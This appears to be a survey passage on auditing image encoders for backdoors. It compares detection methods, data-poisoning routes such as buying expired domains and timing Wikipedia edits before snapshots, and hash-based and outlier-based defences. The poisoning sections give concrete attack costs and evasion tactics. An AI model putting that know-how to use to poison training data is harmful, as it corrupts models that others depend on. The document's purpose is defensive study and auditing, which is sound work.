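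An auditor needs the suspect encoder's embeddings, some clean images and trusted reference encoders, but no examples of triggers. Chen, Dong and colleagues used two reference encoders by default, DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text. During training, the program treats the suspect and reference embeddings of the same clean image as a matched set. It makes mismatched sets by combining embeddings from different images, and learns to give these a higher energy.

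Across seven attacks on an image-only encoder, the AUC ranged from 0.84 to 1 and averaged 0.94. On two attacks on CLIP, it was 0.94 and 0.95. These are the most consistent results of the methods covered here, although the other studies used different encoders and implementations of the attacks.

A second version of the program replaces the suspect embedding with one that fits the references, instead of flagging the image. For the seven image-only attacks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 77.5%. A developer with good reference encoders might prefer to replace the suspect encoder, but repairing the embeddings avoids rebuilding a system that already depends on that encoder.

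### What the energy-gap proof assumes

Chen, Dong and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their score gives mismatched sets a higher energy than matched ones on average. The gap is at least as large as the mutual information between the suspect and reference embeddings, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \;\ge\; I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

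The ideal energy E\* measures how surprising the suspect embedding is, given the reference embeddings. A substitute from another image will usually be surprising if the references contain a lot of information about what the suspect embedding should be. The guaranteed gap is zero if they contain none.

The proof concerns embeddings from randomly mismatched images, so applying it to backdoored inputs assumes that a triggered image acts like a mismatched pair. This is reasonable when the trigger makes the encoder treat a ship as a truck, because the suspect embedding then belongs to a different kind of image, but weaker when the true class and the target are similar, such as two types of aircraft. An attacker also chooses one target, and a result averaged over random mismatches doesn't guarantee a large gap for that target.

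The proof's second part limits the error rate to at most exp(−γ²/8κ²), where γ is the gap and κ measures how widely scores vary. For any score confined to a fixed range, the researchers set κ to half the width of the range. The gap can't be wider than the range, so with this κ the limit is never below exp(−1/2), or about 61%. A useful guarantee would need evidence that the scores vary much less than this κ assumes. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

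### If the reference is poisoned too

DEFUSE and the Platonic defense both assume that their reference encoders respond normally to the trigger. This assumption can fail even for separately trained encoders if they learned from the same poisoned web pages. Any encoder trained on a large crawl might also learn the same unintended trigger if copies of one captioned picture, like the birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, are spread across the web.

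Suppose a trigger makes both the suspect encoder and DINOv2 embed any image containing it as if it showed a banana. DEFUSE would generate a picture of a banana from the suspect encoder's embedding of a triggered photograph. DINOv2 would give the picture and the photograph similar embeddings, so the photograph would pass. In the Platonic defense, the energy would be low because the suspect and reference encoders would both embed the photograph as a banana.

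Chen, Dong and colleagues tested how many corrupted references the repair version of their defence could tolerate out of four:

| Corrupted references | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One | 0% in three cases, 25.7% when it was SigLIP2 |
| Two | 0% to 78.2% |
| Three | 3.9% to 96.0% |
| All four | 100% |

The results depend heavily on which references are corrupted. When two were corrupted, the attack succeeded at most 0.5% of the time if SigLIP2 was clean and at least 46% of the time if it wasn't. The program had evidently come to rely on SigLIP2 more than on the others, so the number of references overstates the protection they provide. The default set-up has only two references and therefore less redundancy.

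An auditor can reduce the risk by choosing reference encoders trained on different data with different methods. For example, DINOv2 doesn't use captions, so false captions shouldn't affect it the way they affect CLIP or SigLIP2. Poisoning that works through images alone could still affect all of them. It also makes sense to scan the references with the same methods used on the suspect encoder.

Contaminated training images seem to be a smaller problem than a contaminated reference. When Chen, Gui and colleagues added as many as 30,000 triggered images, about 3.3% of the total, to the fine-tuning set for DEFUSE's image generator, detection hardly changed. They suggest that the generator's earlier training on ordinary images keeps it from learning the false connection from so few examples.

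Unsuitable images can matter more. When Hou and colleagues trained DeDe's decoder on STL-10 instead of ImageNet, its AUC on BadCLIP fell from 0.925 to 0.798. In another test with fewer triggered images, the same change raised the AUC from 0.903 to 0.936, so the effect is hard to predict. BackdoorIDS avoids both problems because it uses no references or extra images.

### When one image in a hundred is bad

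In most of these tests, half the images had triggers. In practice, nearly all images will be clean, so even a modest false positive rate will produce more false alarms than correct detections. The table applies published error rates to 10,000 images, 100 of which have triggers. The DeDe rates come from a test in which 1% of the images had triggers, and the BackdoorIDS rates come from the tests above.

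| Method and attack | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDe, DRUPE | 99 | 307 | 24% |
| DeDe, BadEncoder | 92 | 822 | 10% |
| DeDe, BadCLIP | 84 | 1,921 | 4% |
| BackdoorIDS, BadEncoder | 96 | 1,721 | 5% |
| BackdoorIDS, BadCLIP on ViT-B/32 | 96 | 2,550 | 4% |
| The same with an 8 × 8 grid | 86 | 660 | 12% |

DeDe's perfect result on the CLIP backdoor would mean no false alarms, but the later re-test makes it doubtful that an auditor could rely on that result.

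Rejecting every flagged image would also deny users results on many clean images. In the DRUPE test, BackdoorIDS flagged 523 triggered images and 2,138 clean ones. If each rejected clean image counts as an error, the system's accuracy on clean images falls from 75% to 56%. Sending flagged images for a slower second check would be more practical.

In a related test, Chen, Gui and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data, let each method remove at most 10% of the data, and retrained the encoder. DEFUSE found 93% of the poisoned images for the CLIP backdoor, and the attack stopped working. It found only 39% for BadEncoder and 44% for SSL-Backdoor, which left both attacks about as effective as before. For BadCLIP it found 73%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 89% to 73%. DeDe found 9% to 16% across the four attacks, little better than removing a tenth of the data at random.

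The researchers then added a second stage, a classifier trained to recognise poisoned images with the help of 10,000 clean ones. Together, DEFUSE and the classifier found at least 99.8% of the poisoned images for all four attacks, and attack success rates fell to 0.1% or less. An auditor could try the same approach on incoming images, provided the 10,000 clean images really are clean.

### Cost per image

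Huang, Li and colleagues timed DeDe and BackdoorIDS on one high-end consumer graphics card:

| System | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet | 0.02 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| CLIP | 0.10 to 0.11 seconds | 0.20 to 0.22 seconds |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.99 seconds | 3.23 seconds |

LLaVA took 9.9 seconds per image on its own, so BackdoorIDS added about a third to the processing time. BackdoorIDS needs no training, but DeDe needs a trained decoder. Training it took 71 minutes on 50,000 images in Hou and colleagues' test, which DeDe's times exclude.

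DEFUSE needs 20 to 30 denoising steps from a large image generator for each image, after fine-tuning on about 900,000 images. The Platonic defense has to run every reference encoder on each image and then a 12-layer network that compares the embeddings.

The order changes if the auditor pays for each embedding. DeDe, DEFUSE and the Platonic defense need one embedding per image from the suspect encoder, while BackdoorIDS needs about 192. At $0.0001 per embedding, checking a million images would cost about $100 in fees with any of the first three methods and about $19,000 with BackdoorIDS.

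## Establishing what images a web-scale corpus contained at training time

Scans of the encoder and checks on its inputs can both miss a backdoor, so an auditor may also want to search the images the encoder learned from. This requires a copy of the images as they were during training, which the publishers of most large web collections never distributed.

### A list of addresses

The best-known collection is LAION-5B, which Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted image addresses and alt-text, the descriptions websites provide for people who can't see the pictures. They downloaded the images and used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to discard pairs whose image and text didn't match well. They released a table of 5.85 billion rows, each with an image's web address, caption, size and a few automatic scores, but not the image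 itself. Publishers avoid distributing images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

Anyone who wants the images in LAION-5B has to download them from the original websites, usually with a free program called img2dataset. Its documentation lists the full dataset at 240 terabytes. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, and likewise publishes their addresses but not the image data.

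Two developers who download the same list of image addresses a year apart will get different images. Every address in CommonPool worked when its creators collected it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried a random 12.8 million of them in April 2025, and 21.4% failed (*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, 2025). *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a success rate of 76.1% (a failure rate of 23.9%) on about 372 million addresses from DataComp. The failure rates in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) and *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) fall between these two.

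Some of the missing images still exist. In Hong and colleagues' download, websites refused the request in 19% of the failures, and some of those images opened normally in a browser. Web archives can't supply most of the missing images. Hong and colleagues looked up 1,000 failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and found records for only 21.3%.

OpenAI never released the image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, or even a list of them. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Because those pairs aren't public, people who want to reproduce CLIP mostly use LAION's lists. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing training data, which makes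 it hard to tell how many recent image generators rely on LAION.

### Replacing an image after publication

A missing image only makes the dataset smaller, but somebody can also put a different image at the same address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning. The publisher finds an image but lists only its address and caption. A developer who visits the address later may receive a different image, and can't use the list to check whether it has changed. The publisher's filters don't help, because the publisher applied them only to the original image.

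The simplest way to take over an address is to buy the domain name it belongs to. Owners only lease domain names, and if they don't renew the lease, anyone can register the name and decide what every address under it returns.

Carlini and colleagues measured how many images were exposed in this way. They looked up every domain on the lists from two data centres, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record. They then checked which expired domains were for sale. In ten datasets, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images. The paper's updated table covers 13 datasets, including three released after the paper first appeared, and gives a range of 0.01% to 0.61%. The table below shows some of the updated figures.

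| Dataset | Year | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61%, or about 600 images |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08%, or about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05%, or about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10%, or about 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01%, or about 232,000 |

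Older lists tend to have a larger share of expired domains, but even a tiny share of a huge list is a lot of images. An attacker can keep the cost low by first buying the domains that host the most images per dollar. For LAION-400M, $60 a year would have bought domains hosting 0.01% of the listed images, or about 40,000.

Even a newly released list of image URLs can be vulnerable to poisoning. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that $1,000 would already buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The dataset had taken nearly a year to collect, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

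The attacker can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list, but can choose addresses whose captions already contain the right words. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on it. The images came from domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total. The model assigned a chosen picture to the attacker's class 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make an image generator's safety filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

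Those 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the collection, which supports Carlini and Terzis's suggestion that the number of poisoned images matters more than the percentage. But both tests used targeted poisoning, so they don't show how many images a backdoor would need.

The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests they received. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and at least half of its requests were for listed images. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. People still downloaded Conceptual Captions, then four years old, at least 29 times a month.

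### Looking for signs of a real attack

To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues also looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different images.

Researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions and checked every domain with more than ten images. They found one whose new owner, a speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains that might have changed hands, but their registrations had lapsed for a while and the owners were the same.

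Nobody had saved the original LAION-400M files, so the researchers compared CLIP embeddings. They counted an image as modified if the similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99. By April 2022, five months after the version they used as the original, 175 million images counted as modified, and by August 183 million did. The small increase suggests that many of the first 175 million were due to differences in processing, such as resizing, and not to changes on the websites. The researchers inspected a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with modified images, including the 700 with the most, and found nothing malicious.

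This is good evidence against a large, careless attack on either dataset before 2023, but much weaker evidence against a small one, because the search skipped domains with few images in one dataset and sampled fewer than one in a thousand in the other. The search would also miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it.

An attacker could also hide by sending the poisoned image only to dataset downloaders. About 77% of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged carried the same identifying text, which is hardcoded in img2dataset. Some websites can evidently tell such programs from ordinary visitors, because they refused Hong and colleagues' downloader but showed the image in a browser. An auditor who opens suspicious addresses in a browser may therefore see a harmless image that the downloader never received.

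The more recent download counts don't settle the matter, because they record whether an address returned an image, not whether that image was the original. Criminals do use expired domains for other purposes. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes a campaign in which somebody bought the lapsed domain of a discontinued analytics service and used it to steal credit card details from customers of more than 40 online shops.

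### Edits that last only a few minutes

Some datasets come from regular snapshots of a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would probably be gone before the next snapshot. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker makes the edit just before the snapshot program reaches the page, so the edit stays in the snapshot permanently even after volunteers undo it on the site.

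When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia, the site produced snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in order of ID at a steady pace. They could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes. From this and the time volunteers took to undo bad edits, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of articles. They made no edits themselves and note that account bans and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

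This mainly threatens text datasets, although several image lists include pictures from Wikipedia articles. The live page can look clean to an auditor when the training copy doesn't. Wikipedia keeps a history of every edit, so the auditor can look for edits in the snapshot that volunteers later undid. Ordinary websites have no such public history.

Wikipedia could prevent most of these attacks by copying articles in random order or by holding each snapshot for a while before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that volunteers undo 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Holding the snapshot for a day and applying trusted corrections would therefore cut the number that get through to about a fifth.

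### Publishing a hash for every image

The remedy for split-view poisoning is the cryptographic hash, the same short code that confirms whether an encoder file is the official release. When the publisher first downloads image x, it computes the hash H(x) and adds it to the list. A developer who later receives x′ computes H(x′) and keeps the image only if

$$H(x') = H(x)$$

An attacker who buys the domain can't in practice find a poisoned image with the same hash as somebody else's picture.

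However, the hash depends on the file's exact bytes, not on what the picture shows, so it no longer matches if a website compresses the photograph a little more, crops it or replaces it with a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues measured how often hashes stop matching by comparing the Conceptual Captions files downloaded in 2018 with the files at the same addresses in 2023.

| Conceptual Captions images | Number | Share of the original |
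|---|---|---|
| Downloaded in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A developer who rejected every image that didn't match its hash in 2023 would have discarded 1.8 million available images, most of them presumably harmless, and trained on a third of the original collection. Newer lists would probably lose a smaller share of their images, because the websites they link to have had less time to change.

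COYO-700M includes a perceptual hash for each image, which is computed from the picture's appearance and tolerates small changes. It doesn't give the same protection, because attackers can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. CommonPool includes two CLIP embeddings for every image, which an auditor could use to find images that have changed a lot. Comparing embeddings has a similar weakness, because a completely different picture can have nearly the same embedding, as in Fu and colleagues' test.

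Even an exact match shows only that the image hasn't changed since the hash was computed. If an attacker put a poisoned image on the web before the publisher collected it, or swapped one in between collection and hashing, the publisher will have hashed the poisoned image, and every later download of it will pass the check. LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B, computed its hashes in March 2023, the year after it released the list. It describes them as hashes of the original images, but an auditor should find out which copy they came from.

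### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets added hashes: Conceptual Captions, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. CommonPool had hashes from the start, as a "safeguard for data poisoning" according to its documentation. The updated table lists three datasets released after the warning, and none of them had hashes.

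LAION's hashes for LAION-5B include MD5, a function for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. An attacker who supplied the original image could have prepared a harmless file and a poisoned one with matching hashes, then swapped them after publication. Someone who only buys an expired domain couldn't do this, because they didn't create the original file.

Hashes protect users only if the download program checks them. Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each of two older face datasets that include hashes, FaceScrub and PubFig, and found that only one script per dataset could check them. They added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, but it is still off by default in version 1.47.0. DataComp's download instructions use img2dataset and don't mention checking hashes.

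By default, img2dataset computes a SHA-256 hash of each file it receives and saves the hash with the caption. If the developer kept these records, an auditor can compare them with the published hashes years later, without downloading anything. The auditor can't hash the stored images instead, because the program normally resizes them to 256 × 256 pixels and saves them as new JPEG files, so their hashes won't match the published ones even if every original was genuine.

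The auditor also needs to know which of the downloaded images the developer used. DataComp-1B, for example, contains only 1.4 billion of CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs. DataComp's organisers encourage participants to publish the IDs of their training samples. The auditor needs the download settings too, because CommonPool's standard settings blur faces in the images. The developer supplies all of these records, and verifying them would require something like a cryptographic proof of training.

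Publishers can avoid the problem by distributing the image files. *MONET* (2026) describes a collection of 103.8 million captioned images that includes the files, so it stays complete even when the original websites disappear. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) explains that its creators could archive the images because they are understood to be in the public domain. Everyone who downloads such a collection can get the same images, including any that were already poisoned when they were collected.

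### What auditors found in LAION-5B

In December 2023, 404 Media reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory had found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, David Thiel, who led the work, started with image URLs that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe, rather than checking all 5.85 billion images. He sent these URLs to PhotoDNA, a service that recognises known abuse images from their appearance. The team also used cryptographic hashes and looked for images with embeddings similar to those of confirmed cases.

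LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later. It compared its stored image hashes with 16.2 million hashes of known material from two child protection organisations, and with a list from Stanford (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It could do this only because it had computed the hashes the year before as a defence against poisoning.

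The two organisations' lists accounted for at most 1,147 of the removed links, so at least 1,089 matched only the Stanford list. Comparing hashes with the two large lists alone would have missed almost half of what LAION removed. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but this applies only to material its partners knew about by July 2024. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that the absence of a match gives no information about unknown images.

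Auditors looking for poison are in a worse position because there is no comparable list of known poisoned images, and an attacker can make new ones for each attack. Auditors therefore need algorithms that search the data for suspicious patterns.

Cleaning the list doesn't change models trained on the old one. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the new release but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". Encoders trained on the original list in 2022 are also harder to audit now, because LAION has withdrawn that list and asked people to delete it. The new version, Re-LAION-5B, omits tens of millions of the original entries, since LAION also removed pairs that its filters flagged as likely unsafe. An auditor who searches only the new version could miss poison that was in the old one.

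### What auditors found in CommonPool

Hong and colleagues looked for personal information in their random 0.1% sample of CommonPool. They used software to read text in the images, searched that text and the captions for key terms, and inspected the matches by hand. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates.

Hong and colleagues searched one thousandth of CommonPool for résumés, for example, using keywords such as "curriculum vitae". They found 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After discarding illegible and obviously fake documents, they had 805. They then looked online for the people named and confirmed that 168 of the documents matched somebody's profile or news coverage. This corresponds to about 168,000 résumés in the whole of CommonPool, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. They treat this as a lower bound, since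 their keywords didn't catch every résumé and some of the people named may have had private profiles or none at all.

They also tested CommonPool's face blurring by running a second face detector on 100,000 random samples and checking the results by hand. They estimate that the blurring misses at least 100 million faces in the full collection.

Random sampling works well for things that are common and easy to recognise. Poison may be neither. Suppose CommonPool contains k poisoned images. The chance that a random 0.1% sample includes at least one of them is

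$$P = 1 - 0.999^k$$

If the collection contains 300 poisoned images, the number Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor, the chance that the sample includes at least one is only 26%. With 1,000 it is 63%. The auditor would then have to recognise that image among 12.8 million. A résumé contains words to search for, but a poisoned image may be an ordinary photograph with a small patch in the corner, or a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat. An audit like this can show that a collection contains a certain kind of material, but finding no poison would be very weak evidence that there is none.

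### What the law requires developers to disclose

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers must name the large public datasets they used, describe their other sources in general terms, and describe the measures they took to remove illegal content. Providers that collected data from the web must also list the domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%.

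In these summaries, a provider that trained on LAION-5B would have to name it, which is more than many developers disclose now. An auditor could also check whether any of the listed domains had changed owners before the provider collected the data. LAION-400M covers about 5.6 million domains with an average of 73 images each. An attacker who wants 40,000 images for $60 can afford only a handful of domains, so each would need to host thousands of images and would probably be large enough to make a top-10% list. An attacker who needs only 1,000 images could use smaller domains that wouldn't appear.

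But the summary wouldn't let anyone search for poison. The template doesn't ask for individual image addresses, captions or hashes, and the law's main aim is to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. An auditor might learn that a domain was in the training data, but not what its images looked like when they were downloaded.

Many image encoders may not need a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. An encoder that produces only embeddings doesn't fit that description. A multimodal language model built on the encoder may well fit it, but it is unclear how much its provider would have to disclose about data another company used to train the encoder.

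## Searching a pre-training corpus for poisoned samples

An auditor who has some or all of the training images can search them for poison. In a labelled dataset, a detector can take one class at a time and look for images that differ from the rest, such as stop signs among images labelled "speed limit". Self-supervised training data has no classes to search this way. Some collections have no text at all. Others have web captions, but these often describe their images badly even without tampering, so an odd caption is weak evidence of an attack.

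Detectors designed for labelled data do poorly without labels. *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) adapted five of them to unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. The best found an average of 26% of the poisoned images across three attacks.

Poisoned samples are also rare. In the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that Huang and colleagues could download, a poisoning rate of 0.01% means 230 poisoned images. Even if a detector caught all 230, wrongly flagging 1% of the clean images would add about 23,000 false positives.

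### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues found that rarity can make poison easier to detect. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a CLIP model on the suspect data in the ordinary way, so that it learns any backdoor the data contains.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs and compute their embeddings.
3. For each image in the batch, measure how isolated its embedding is, counting both images and captions as possible neighbours.
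4. Repeat until every image has a score, then inspect or remove the images with the highest scores.

The simplest measure of isolation is the k-distance, which is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set k to 16. A large k-distance means that the surrounding region is sparse, but some kinds of picture are naturally more spread out than others. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, allows for this by comparing a point's k-distance with those of its neighbours:

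$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here NN_k(q) is the set of q's k nearest neighbours. Suppose k is 3, a point has a k-distance of 0.6, and its neighbours have k-distances of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. Dividing the point's k-distance by each of theirs gives 3, 2.4 and 2, which average to a score of 2.47. A point with a k-distance of 0.25 and the same neighbours scores 1.03. The first point is in a much sparser region than its neighbours, while the second is in a region about as dense as theirs.

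Dimensionality-aware outlier detection, or DAO, adds a correction. On a flat surface, doubling a distance covers four times the area, but in a solid it covers eight times the volume. The same ratio of distances therefore means a bigger difference in density when the points spread out in more dimensions. DAO raises each ratio to the power of d_o, an estimate of the number of dimensions in which the points around neighbour o spread out:

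$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{d_o}$$

If d_o is 2 for all three neighbours in the example, the scores become 6.25 and 1.09. If d_o is 1, DAO is the same as SLOF.

### Why a low poisoning rate makes poison stand out

Images with the trigger have similar embeddings, so they might not look isolated in a search of the whole collection. If there were 230 of them, the 16 nearest neighbours of each would probably be poisoned too.

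Random batches break up this group. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 images contains 0.1 poisoned images on average. If it does contain one, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is

$$0.9999^{1023} \approx 0.90$$

The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then ordinary images some distance away, while a clean image usually has similar images close by. A few more poisoned images in the batch would make little difference, because the 16th nearest neighbour would still be clean. Huang and colleagues used batches to save computing time, but by this reasoning batches also help the method work.

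They tested higher poisoning rates with a patch trigger:

| Share of data poisoned | Poisoned images in a batch of 2,048, on average | AUC of k-distance | AUC of SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.954 | 0.630 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, a poisoned image has many poisoned neighbours and SLOF performs poorly. Raising k to 256 includes neighbours beyond these and restores performance. By this reasoning, detection should start to suffer at a rate of about 1%, yet both measures still worked at 5%. Huang and colleagues observed that the poisoned region is sparser than the regions around clean images, which may explain the difference.

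### Results on Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues tried ten attacks on each of two image encoders. On ResNet-50, SLOF and DAO had an AUC above 0.97 for every attack. The results on ViT-B/16 were less consistent.

| Attack | ResNet-50, SLOF | ViT-B/16, SLOF | ViT-B/16, k-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with false captions | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.985 |
| Patch with true captions ("clean-label") | 0.971 | 0.715 | 0.692 |
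| Faint picture blended into the image | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.997 |
| Three triggers with three targets | 0.987 | 0.862 | 0.783 |
| Targeted poisoning of one image | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.957 |

In the clean-label attack, the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target, here a banana, so the poisoned pairs are ordinary apart from the patch. The backdoor that SLOF had trouble finding was also weak. The attack succeeded only 19% of the time on ViT-B/16, compared with 95% on ResNet-50.

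DAO has the better theoretical justification, but plain k-distance did better on half of the ViT-B/16 attacks. The model used for the search can have a different architecture from the one under audit. Huang and colleagues suggest searching with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data.

Even an AUC of 0.999 leaves many false alarms when poison is this rare. To catch 95% of the images poisoned with the patch, SLOF on ResNet-50 also had to flag 0.25% of the clean ones. In a set of 2.3 million pairs, it would flag about 5,750 clean images and 219 poisoned ones, so only about one flagged image in 27 would be poisoned. For the clean-label attack, it would have to flag 11% of the clean images, or more than 250,000.

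Scoring the whole dataset took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. This doesn't include training the CLIP model, which took about 100 GPU-hours. Two detectors adapted from supervised learning took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware and were less reliable.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls the model's training and tries to lower the poisoned images' SLOF scores. The detection AUC still rose slightly, to 1.000. They argue that an image would have to look normal in every possible random batch to escape detection. However, they tested only one trigger. An attacker who can only publish images on the web would also have to evade the search in other ways, such as choosing images and captions that blend in.

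### Removing a tenth of the data

A developer who wants a safe encoder can discard all the flagged images without identifying which are poisoned. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 CLIP model on the rest. For seven of the nine attacks they tested this way, the success rate fell to 0.6% or less. The exceptions were an attack whose trigger imitates a photo filter, which succeeded 9.6% of the time, and one that combines three triggers with three targets, which succeeded 15% of the time. Adding image-only and text-only objectives to the training reduced every attack's success rate to 0.3% or less.

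Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most one percentage point. Removing less data can also work; 1% was enough for the patch, while other triggers needed 5% to 10%.

Removing the most isolated 10% of samples is an easy way to protect a new model, but an auditor can learn little from it about whether there was an attack, because even a clean collection has a most isolated 10%.

### The birthday cake

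Huang and colleagues ranked the original Conceptual Captions images, which they hadn't poisoned, by DAO score and inspected the top-ranked ones by hand. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites had served in place of missing pictures, so the original captions no longer matched. Removing such pairs doesn't harm a model, which helps explain why filtering barely affected accuracy.

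The search also found 798 images of birthday cakes, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They made up about 0.03% of the data, which is more than a patch backdoor needs. But a batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs would contain fewer than one of them on average, so they looked as isolated as deliberately poisoned samples.

Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP to test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger. Starting from one of the cake pictures, they ran a 250-step search for a small, smooth pattern that would make ordinary ImageNet photographs match the cake caption.

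The pattern it recovered from their own CLIP model worked on 92.38% of test images. The one from the public OpenCLIP model, a ResNet-50 trained on Conceptual 12M, worked on 98.92%.

Trigger inversion can also find patterns that fool a clean model, so as a control, the researchers repeated the search on their own model with the caption "a photo of great white shark", which had no such history. Two attempts produced patterns that worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time.

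The control supports their explanation but isn't a fair comparison, because the shark searches started from random noise and the cake search started from a cake. Any good CLIP model will match a photograph to a cake caption if a picture of a cake covers enough of the photograph. A more convincing test would be to start a search from a shark, or to remove the 798 pictures, retrain the model and check whether the cake pattern stops working. The count of 798 comes from Conceptual Captions rather than the larger dataset used to train the OpenCLIP model.

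The researchers' view that the backdoor is unintentional seems plausible, since an attacker would gain little from making a model see birthday cakes, and the caption reads like one a stock-image site might give to a whole series of pictures. But their test doesn't measure intent, and an attacker could produce the same 798 pairs, outlier scores and recovered trigger. An auditor looking for evidence of a deliberate attack would have to find out which websites hosted the pictures, who ran those sites and when the copies appeared.

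### Poison in data without captions

Searching for isolated images works much less well for some other attacks. When Chen, Gui and colleagues re-tested the search while introducing DEFUSE, its AUPRC was 0.96 on the CLIP backdoor from Carlini and Terzis, but 0.52 on SSL-Backdoor, 0.51 on BLTO and 0.47 on CTRL. Guessing would score about 0.5. They conclude that poisoned images aren't unusually isolated in encoders trained on images alone.

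This fits SSL-Backdoor and BLTO, which were tested on an image-only encoder. Huang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.999 on BLTO with a captioned dataset and a ResNet-50 CLIP model, so how the encoder learns evidently matters. That doesn't explain the result for CTRL, which is listed in the re-test as an attack on a CLIP encoder.

Half of the images in the re-test appear to have contained triggers, which could have disadvantaged a method that relies on triggers being rare. But the results were similar in the filtering test, where only 1% of the images were poisoned. The method found 94% of the poisoned images for the CLIP backdoor but only 8.5% for SSL-Backdoor, slightly fewer than removing images at random would have caught.

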